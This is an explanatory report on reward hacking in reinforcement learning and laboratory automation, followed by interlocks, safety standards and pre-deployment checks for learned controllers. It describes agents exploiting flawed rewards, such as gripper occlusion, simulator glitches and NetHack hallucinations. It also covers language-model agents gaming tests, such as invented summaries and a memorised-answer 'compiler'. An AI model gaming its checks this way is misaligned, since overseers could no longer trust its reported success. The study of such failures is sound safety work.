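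Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom removes the problem if each policy cleans the same rooms every day, but not if policies can act at random. Switching from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the attic on half of all days raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not remove the problem.

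Almost any reward that leaves something out is hackable by this standard, including those in the eight cases above. But the definition requires only that a harmful pair of policies exist, not that training would ever move from one to the other. Documented failures show which gaps a search has found.

### The measurement is fooled

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people's judgments replace a written reward. A person watches two short video clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The program fits a reward function to many such choices and trains the policy on it. In one task, the robot had to grasp an object with a gripper. The policy learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object, so that the gripper only appeared to be holding the object. The judges saw the scene from one angle and could not gauge depth well. The team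 fixed this by adding thick white lines as depth cues.

False camera readings similarly misled Bayesian optimisation on hardware at ARES. The HIL-SERL team guarded against this problem on real robot arms by training their success classifier on extra examples.

### The model is exploited

The best-known example of an exploited model is in *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and used them to fit a neural network that predicts what happens next and whether the player dies. The controller then trained entirely inside this model. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

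In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that stopped the model's monsters from shooting in some rounds. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the model's internal memory, which made such flaws easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", which sets how random the model's predictions are.

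| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with the highest scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so that row shows a broken model more than an exploit. Adding randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn. The ensemble of 25 models used for DIII-D is also meant to make model flaws harder to exploit.

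Simulators written by hand have flaws too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from AI researchers of unexpected behaviour. In one, agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator got rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall. A policy that relies on such a flaw will fail on a real machine.

### The surroundings are used

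*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a failure on hardware. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which builds many candidates, scores them, and combines and varies the best. Although this is not RL, it also searches for a high score by trial and error.

The aim was a ten-transistor circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Transistor circuits almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. This extra reward gave the search a starting point but also created the flaw in the objective.

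Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators that reached the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that they produced weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. The circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring program sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, so the radio signals looked steady enough to score well.

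Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed without it.

Only a policy trained on real equipment can learn to use the surroundings in this way, because a simulator contains just what its designers put there. Repeating a successful run on another day, with nearby equipment switched off, would expose some of the ways a policy depends on its surroundings.

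### A needed quantity is missing

In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Martin Riedmiller, one of the TCV project's lead researchers, described a failure of this kind on the tokamak itself. An early policy kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists in Lausanne agreed that the strategy was new, but asked the team not to use it again because they feared something would break. The team retrained the policy without control of those coils. This may be the incident that led to the reward for similar ohmic currents, although that remedy was different.

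The table shows what designers in five of the eight cases added after an objective fell short.

| Equipment | Problem | Addition | Where the problem appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | Shaping coils did the work of an ohmic coil and strained the structure | Reward for similar ohmic currents | Hardware |
| DIII-D | Rotation stayed off target | Penalty on accumulated error | Hardware |
| Quadrotor | Aggressive control settings caused a crash | Limit on angular velocity | Hardware |
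| AlphaFlow | Falling quality could count as progress | Credit only for increases in quality | Design of the reward |
| OP3 footballer | Knee gears broke and the robot toppled forwards | Knee-torque penalty and upright reward | Hardware |

The DIII-D case is the least certain, because Sonker and colleagues attributed the offset mainly to differences between measurements. The trim-coil penalty on Injector 2 seems to have been added as a precaution rather than to fix a problem that had already occurred.

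In three of the five cases, the objective omitted a quantity related to machine damage rather than task success. Engineers know not to strain a tokamak's structure or break a robot's knees, so they may not think to specify this. Some omissions are harmless, as when TCV's policy produced a plasma with low elongation that nobody had asked for.

A reward can also count gains but not the losses that make them possible. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The shields regrow, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of winning the battle. The doubled penalty in the ARES reward discourages such cycles.

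### How often a score misleads

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, measured a rate in simulated optics experiments where four language models chose the actions, such as which pattern to project next. In beam shaping, the models adjusted a mask to form laser light into a target pattern. In structured-light reconstruction, they projected patterns onto an object to work out its shape from camera images. In interferometry, they measured the phase of light from interference fringes.

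The language models always received a performance score. In half of the experimental conditions, they also received physical diagnostics, each measuring how far one observable requirement was from being met. For example, one diagnostic detects light outside the target region.

The simulator also held a reference, such as the object's true surface, which the team used to calculate the real performance. The language models never saw the reference or the result. Since they could not aim for that result, it provided an independent check on the score.

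Both the score and the real performance vary a little between repeated measurements, so Xu and colleagues used repeated tests to set a tolerance for each. They counted a false increase when the score rose by more than its tolerance but the real performance did not. Because the choice of tolerances affects the totals, they repeated the analysis with 25 combinations. The large difference between the two kinds of feedback remained in all of them.

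The table gives the share of decisions that produced a false increase. The experiment included 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems.

| Instruction to the language model | Score alone | Score and diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Give priority to raising the score at once | 39.0% | 1.9% |

The tasks and available actions were the same in both rows, so the rise from 23.6% to 39.0% came from optimizing the score harder. In beam shaping, the score did not fully count light outside the target region, so it could rise as light moved there. In structured-light reconstruction, the measured area could grow without any increase in valid depth readings. False increases were less common in interferometry, where a better score usually meant a better result.

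In another test, Xu and colleagues combined all the diagnostics into one extra number, which is especially relevant to RL because its reward is a single number. False increases fell from 39.5% with the score alone to 11.6% with that number added, and to 2.3% when the diagnostics stayed separate. Adding the missing conditions to a reward may remove much of the problem, but not all. Designers can also give an RL policy the separate diagnostics as inputs, but it will learn to correct the problems they reveal only if doing so raises the reward.

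In a larger test on 270 problems, the language models with diagnostics reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four simpler strategies. Much of the benefit seems to come from the diagnostics, because a fixed rule that used them without a language model needed only 0.9% more of the experimental budget.

The rates come from digital twins, which are simulations of particular instruments. The team later ran selected procedures on three real instruments to test whether they worked, but these runs didn't measure how often the score was misleading. The language models also weren't trained on the tasks and relied on general knowledge and a record of the current experiment. An RL policy repeats whatever raised its reward over thousands or millions of steps, so it could produce false increases more often with the same flawed score.

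### Do more capable agents exploit flaws more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting epidemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained policies with networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times bigger than the smallest. The larger networks tended to earn more of the written reward and less of the true reward. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

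One policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 m/s and slow to 28 m/s when another car joins. If the new car also reaches 28 m/s, the average speed of all 21 cars is 28 m/s. If it stops on the slip road instead, the average rises to 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 m/s, although the stopped car never finishes its journey. Policies that used small networks learned to let the car join, while those that used large networks stopped it.

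Longer training had a similar effect in the Atari game, and finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task. A reward that works with a small network or coarse actions may therefore fail suddenly and without warning after an upgrade. However, Pan and colleagues chose rewards that they knew to be flawed, and four of the nine did no harm, so their results show that greater capability can expose a flaw but not that it usually does.

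Later evidence comes mostly from language models and is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, the model can invent a summary of an article whose file is empty. They compared four pairs of models before and after RL training for reasoning, and the trained models took the unintended action 32% to 170% more often. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the models without this training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

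*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend to Pan and colleagues. It asked AI agents to write 30 large programs. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that tested the features in combination. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. More capable models did better on the hidden tests, although none completely closed the gap between the two sets. This is weak evidence against Pan and colleagues' result, because the gap also includes ordinary mistakes, such as failing to make two features work together. Some failures were clearly exploits, however, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers.

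*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that RL raised the visible reward in simple test worlds but did not improve a hidden measure of safety. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, had the same problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as tasks became harder. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), covers two earlier studies of reward hacking and rates the evidence as consistent but weak.

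Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. A more capable agent can do more tasks properly, without cheating, but it can also find exploits that weaker agents miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from NetHack, a dungeon game in which agents had to find a character called the Oracle. One agent, trained with a reward based on a language model's judgments, reached an unprecedented recorded success rate of 40%. It had learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like random characters. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had used the same test without finding this flaw. A laboratory that adopts a stronger algorithm should therefore test its reward again, even if the old policy never exploited it.

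### Why there are so few reports from hardware

Few failures of written objectives on physical equipment have been recorded. Among the failures that Dharna and colleagues collected, only the strained TCV coils and the evolved circuit involved laboratory hardware. The eight cases add the false camera readings at ARES, a drone crash, broken robot gears and several falls. None of these reports includes the number of objectives the team tried, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

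Such failures may really be rare on hardware. Most of the policies were trained in simulation, where researchers can discover a bad reward without damaging anything. Tight limits, such as letting AlphaFlow choose from only four liquids, also leave fewer ways to exploit a reward. Relatively few teams have run RL on equipment like this.

Teams may also fix failures without publishing them. Felici and Tracey both mention several attempts at the TCV reward, but most of the rejected versions are not on record. The Lausanne physicists' request to stop using the coils came out in an interview. Dharna and colleagues write that researchers seldom document such cases formally, and 16 of their 26 accounts had not been published before.

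Both explanations are probably partly right. Limits and simulation help explain why the known failures did little damage, but a lack of published failures is poor evidence that the rewards were sound. Teams could settle the question by publishing the rewards they rejected and what each policy did, as the Injector 2 team did with its interlock counts.

### Finding a false success

The most direct way to check a reward is to take a second measurement that the reward does not use. An oscilloscope revealed the evolved radio, and hidden tests revealed the memorised compiler. For the real structured-light instrument, Xu and colleagues measured the object separately with a laser profiler accurate to 0.5 µm.

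The second measurement should not share the weaknesses of the one used in the reward. Another camera beside the first would not have shown the gap between the gripper and the object, but a camera at the side would have. A chemistry laboratory can use nuclear magnetic resonance to check the results of a mass spectrometer.

Once designers add the second measurement to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit that measurement's flaws too, so they need another independent check. Repeatedly revising the reward until the second measurement looks good can cause the same problem more slowly. Designers can reduce this risk by saving some measurements for a final test.

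An independent measurement may be slow or expensive, but it does not have to cover every run. If a policy exploits the same flaw every time, one check will reveal it. If it does so in a tenth of runs, checking ten randomly chosen runs has a 65% chance of catching it, and checking thirty has a 96% chance.

Designers should also look closely at the runs with the highest scores, because successful exploits tend to be among them. In Doom, a nearly perfect score was a sign that the monsters had stopped firing. The NetHack team discovered the hallucinations when they examined how their agent had achieved its record. In another StarCraft II experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, rewards rose steadily and training seemed to be going well until the researchers looked at the agents' behaviour. The agents were leaving the permitted area, which handed control to the game's competent built-in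 player.

For a physical machine, this means replaying the best simulated runs before trying the policy on hardware, and plotting quantities the reward leaves out, such as coil forces, joint torques and actuator commands. Watching a video is not enough, since the people who misjudged the gripper were watching video too. It also helps to check a random sample of ordinary runs, because some exploits raise the score only slightly.

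## Limits the policy cannot override, and checks before it takes control

A policy trained on a flawed reward can still run on expensive equipment if a separate interlock system stops the machine before anything breaks. Accelerators, factories and chemical plants had interlocks long before RL.

### Dumping the beam of the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN is designed to store 362 MJ in each of its two proton beams. *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (Apollonio, Baer and colleagues, 2015) cites simulations in which such a beam penetrates 20 m of copper.

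More than 3,600 monitors around the ring detect stray protons, according to Schmidt's *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*. If one reading exceeds its threshold, the beam interlock system prevents the injection of new beam and triggers fast "kicker" magnets, which deflect both beams out of the ring and into graphite blocks.

The fastest monitors detect a beam loss in 40 µs. The beam takes 88.9 µs to go round the ring, and the system removes all of it within three turns of detection, so the whole response can take about 0.3 ms. The fastest failure the designers considered for a circulating beam is a loss of power to certain magnets near the experiments. If this happened without protection, the beam could damage equipment within ten turns, or 0.9 ms. A second type of monitor therefore measures the current in these magnets and can trigger the dump before the beam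 hits anything.

### Cooling an ITER plasma before it damages the wall

The ITER tokamak will store up to 1 GJ of magnetic energy. To protect it from disruptions, engineers designed 27 injectors that fire pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma. The pellets shatter on the way in, and the neon radiates the plasma's energy over the whole wall instead of a few places. *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy* (Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues, 2025) reports a response time of about 17 ms from trigger to injection.

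At the start of a disruption, the plasma loses its heat in about 1 ms. The trigger therefore has to come at least 17 ms earlier to protect the wall from that heat. Without mitigation, the plasma current takes at least 35 ms to die away, so a late trigger can still reduce the later heating and the magnetic forces.

The protection therefore depends partly on prediction. *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger* (Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues) reports that predictors fitted to past discharges typically catch 80–90% of disruptions. They need examples from the machine, so they are not available when it first starts, and they become outdated as operation changes.

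In the preliminary design that Pautasso and colleagues describe, ITER's central interlock system can fire the injectors without a request from the plasma controller, and takes over if that controller fails. But it uses the controller's latest plan for which injectors to fire and when, so a fault in the controller could leave the interlock with an unsuitable plan.

### Stopping a robot or a chemical feed

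On an industrial robot, opening the gate of its enclosure, stepping through a light curtain or pressing an emergency button triggers a safety-rated stop. The safety circuit cuts power to the motors either immediately or after braking the arm. If the arm takes 0.5 s to stop after someone crosses the light curtain, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the curtain must be at least that far from the arm's reach. Stopping takes longer at high speed or with a heavy load. Engineers therefore have to test the stop at the highest speed and load the policy could command, not just those it normally uses.

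A trip in a chemical plant consists of a temperature or pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve that closes the feed. It usually responds within seconds, but ingredient already in the vessel may keep reacting and heating the mixture. In the earlier example, the reaction could heat the mixture by 100°C. If a quarter of the ingredient has not reacted when the valve closes, the temperature can still rise by 25°C without cooling. A vessel that is safe up to 120°C therefore needs a trip set at 95°C or lower.

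A policy could invalidate this calculation without approaching the trip temperature. Most reactions are slower when cold, so feeding the ingredient quickly into a cold vessel lets more of it build up unreacted. If half has not reacted, the temperature could rise by 50°C, and a trip at 95°C would be too late. A maximum feed rate and a minimum vessel temperature would prevent this.

### Why protection is separate from the controller

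If one program both controls a machine and protects it, a single fault can cause a dangerous action and disable the protection against it. Wherever possible, engineers therefore give the protection its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the machine. Schmidt recommends that critical protection not depend on complex software, an operating system or the general computer network. No one should be able to change the most important thresholds remotely.

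The protection also has to be fail-safe, meaning that its own faults stop the machine. At the LHC, for example, disconnecting the cable that triggers the kicker magnets makes them fire. A policy running on an ordinary computer can then crash, freeze or send nonsense without preventing the protection from stopping the machine.

A software safety filter usually lacks this independence, because it often shares the policy's sensors and computer, so it does not replace the trip.

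### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Designers identify the hazards, decide how much to reduce each risk, and give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 requires failure on fewer than 1 in 10 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 3 requires failure on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Apollonio and colleagues place the LHC's beam interlock system at SIL 3.

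IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical works and other process plants. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment as the current version of the standard's main part. The standard covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the ordinary control system does not meet the standard, the safety system must be independent enough that a fault in the control system cannot compromise it.

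ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the cells in which they work. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says the previous edition required safety functions to meet performance level d and category 3. These mean that a function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours and that no single fault may disable it. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements and adds cybersecurity requirements, according to ANSI, the American standards body. In September 2026 it became a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive, so manufacturers can use it to show that they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

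These standards cover the safety function in much more detail than the controller it protects. A robot's stop has to meet the same requirements whether the robot runs a program written by a person or a learned policy.

The position is less settled if a learned program carries out the safety function itself. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) records that voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. The draft divides AI software into three classes:

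- Engineers can develop and check class I software using existing safety standards.
- Class II software needs additional methods.
- No adequate set of methods is known for class III.

BSI's draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies to class I and, with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. For class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. A large neural-network policy would probably not qualify as class I, because engineers cannot trace its behaviour to readable rules.

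TS 22440 is also unfinished, and its part on examples was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026. For now, teams can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping the policy out of the safety function and using conventional safety functions to protect the equipment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes this arrangement for equipment that an AI system controls.

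### Whether research equipment falls under them

The standards are not laws, although regulations, contracts or site rules can require them. The draft of IEC 61508 mainly covers harm to people and the environment, but allows designers to use it to protect equipment too. A policy that could ruin a magnet but not hurt anyone may therefore fall outside any binding requirement.

Schmidt writes that CERN's LHC team borrowed many ideas from IEC 61508 without strictly applying it. The team defined its own "protection integrity levels", which rank each hazard by its likelihood and by the damage and downtime it would cause. The system that protects people is strictly separate, though it can also trigger a beam dump.

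The Machinery Directive excludes machines built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. ISO 10218 does not directly apply to small legged robots such as the OP3 and Go1, because they are not industrial robots. IEC 61511 was written for process plants rather than experiments on 10 µL droplets. Employers still have to protect the people in the room, but protecting the equipment is often the laboratory's own decision, which helps explain why practice varies so much.

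### What a trip cannot prevent

Some faults cause damage before any trip can act. If a kicker magnet at the LHC misfires, the protons hit something before the interlock system can respond, so CERN places absorbers where the misdirected beam would go. The position of the collimators, which intercept stray protons, also matters. Schmidt calculates that if a 500 MJ beam suddenly moved sideways by 1.7 times its width, a collimator four beam widths from the centre would receive 35 MJ and explode, while one at six widths would receive less than 0.1 MJ. Limiting how far a policy can move the beam in one step provides similar protection without the need to detect a fault.

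Invalid data can also make a correct controller do harm. In March 2011, a beam position monitor at the LHC gave a large false reading. The automatic feedback system tried to correct it, pushing the real beam further off course until the beam was lost. An RL policy that relied on the same monitor could make the same mistake. Schmidt suggests a software interlock on the strength of the correcting magnets, because unusually strong corrections would reveal the problem even if the position reading did not.

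Trips also do not prevent wear or wasted time. The football robots' hip joints came loose during ordinary play, and on DIII-D the electron temperature stayed about 40% above its target, but no limit ended the discharge. Teams need separate limits on wear, such as a maximum number of magnet reversals per hour, and a rule for abandoning a run that is not producing useful data.

### The cost of frequent trips

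Filling the LHC takes about 10 minutes and accelerating the beams another 20, so an unnecessary beam dump loses at least half an hour. If each of the 88 interlocks during training on Injector 2 had lost half an hour, the total would have been 44 hours instead of the estimated 37 minutes. At ITER, an unnecessary trigger would end the discharge, and new pellets could take up to 30 minutes to form.

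Engineers can reduce false trips by combining sensors. Suppose that each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real fault in a given period, and that the sensors fail independently.

| Rule for tripping | Chance of a false trip | Chance of missing a fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

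A common choice is to use three sensors and act when at least two detect a violated limit, because this reduces both missed violations and false alarms. It helps less if all three sensors can fail together, for example because they share a power supply.

Frequent trips also reduce the safety margin. If a trip fails to act once in 1,000 demands, one demand a year leads to a failure about once in 1,000 years, but the chance of at least one failure in 88 demands is about 8%. A policy that explores by setting off interlocks can therefore make an unchanged protection system inadequate. Designers have to account for the trips they expect during training when they decide how reliable the system must be.

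People may also be tempted to disable an interlock that trips too often. Schmidt accepts that teams sometimes have to do this during commissioning and special tests. The LHC allows it for some interlocks, but only with a beam too weak to cause damage.

### Checks before the policy takes control

The checks can start in simulation. Santamaria Garcia (2026), in *Dedicated AI/ML Accelerator Test Facility*, recommends freezing the trained policy and testing it for 100 to 1,000 simulated episodes from starting conditions it has not seen. If it completes 300 without a failure, its true failure rate in the simulator is probably below 1%, though the rate on the machine may be higher.

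A timing test then runs the policy on the computer that will control the machine, with all the other software running. The slowest responses matter more than the average. A policy that acts 10,000 times a second and is late once in 10,000 steps will be late about once a second. Santamaria Garcia and colleagues estimate that policies on ordinary processors can typically act about 100 times a second. For a much faster task at the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe, a team ran the policy on special hardware and completed each control cycle in 2.7 µs.

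Replaying recorded measurements tests whether the policy receives the right inputs. It can reveal a wrong unit, a reversed sign or a missing sensor, and the team can compare the policy's commands with what operators did. But the recording does not change in response to the policy, so replay cannot show whether those commands would have worked.

Next, the policy can run live beside the existing controller while the computer records the policy's commands without sending them to the machine. This tests the policy under real delays and sensor faults, and shows how often it would have exceeded a limit. The test has the same weakness as replay, because the existing controller keeps the machine in conditions that the policy might not have maintained.

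Before the policy controls anything, the team should also check that each command has the intended effect. Santamaria Garcia lists several ways this can fail: software converts units wrongly, hardware clips a command, or an interlock rejects it. The control program should therefore read back the setting the hardware actually applied and wait for the machine to settle before taking the next measurement.

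The first real trials should be short and use little energy. CERN starts the LHC with a weak beam, and ITER's engineers plan to test its injectors at low plasma currents, before the injectors become essential. A short trial limits the number of mistakes a policy can make, but it also ends before slow ones show up. The gradual rise in beam loss on Injector 2 appeared only when the policy ran overnight. Teams should therefore lengthen trials in stages, and raise the power separately so that they can tell which change caused a problem.

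The team also needs a tested way to switch back to the conventional controller. If a policy holds a magnet at 12 A and the idle controller's last command was 9 A, switching back would suddenly change the current by 3 A. To prevent such jumps, the idle controller has to track the machine's actual settings. The switch also has to happen while the conventional controller can still recover. For TCV's most unstable plasma, a displacement of 0.5 cm grows to 2 cm in about 1 ms. If the conventional controller can correct at most 2 cm, the program has about ten control steps to detect the problem and switch.

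If the policy continues to learn on the machine, each update is in effect a new controller. Santamaria Garcia recommends keeping every version, being able to restore an earlier one, and requiring a new version to pass predefined tests before it replaces the old one.

### The eight cases compared

The table uses one main example where a case includes several machines.

| Equipment | Where the policy learned | How the team expressed limits | First step on hardware | What could stop it |
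|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV tokamak | Physics simulator | Termination conditions and reward terms | Took over a plasma that a conventional controller had formed | Disruption, or the end of a discharge of at most 3 s |
| DIII-D tokamak (rotation and temperature) | Models of past discharges | Pressure term in the reward, limits on commands | Took over at 1.5 s, one discharge per final policy | Input checks, or the end of the discharge |
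| ARES accelerator | Fast simulator | Maximum step size, double penalty for a worse beam | Short tuning runs | Operators, between steps |
| Injector 2 cyclotron | Live machine | Restricted settings, interlock penalty | Beam at 1% of the usual setup current | PSI's interlocks and the team's extra layer |
| SafeOpt on a drone | Live flights | Only gains that the model predicted to be safe | Known safe gains | The team, between flights |
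| AlphaFlow | Real droplets | Four permitted liquids, small volumes | Every sequence of three additions | Loss of a usable droplet |
| OP3 football robot | Physics simulator | Reward penalties, limited joint range | Zero-shot trials | Falls, or the people running the trial |
| HIL-SERL robot arms | Real arms | Limits on contact force | Human demonstrations | Operator takeover |

All eight teams used more than the reward to restrict the policy. Most also limited the commands that could reach the equipment. The TCV team relied more on what the policy had learned to avoid in training, which was acceptable because the machine can survive a disruption.

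The teams differed most in where they trained the policy. Those with a good simulator used it, because trials there were cheap and harmless. The Injector 2, AlphaFlow and HIL-SERL teams trained on real equipment, where a typical failure wasted seconds of beam time, a tiny droplet or one attempt at a task. The DIII-D teams had neither a good enough simulator nor cheap trials, so they used archived data.

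Whether a person could intervene depended largely on the speed of the equipment. An ARES operator has 10 to 20 seconds between steps, and a person can take over a slow robot arm, but nobody can react in time to a plasma that becomes unstable within a millisecond.

A policy on ITER would need stricter protection than any of these eight. Jachmich and colleagues expect disruption mitigation to become mandatory above a plasma current of 11 MA, and ITER is designed to reach 15 MA. Kruezi (2024), in *Disruption mitigation*, warns that melted components could halt operation for long repairs. Operators would therefore have to show that the mitigation injectors work at lower currents before a policy could control the plasma at full current.
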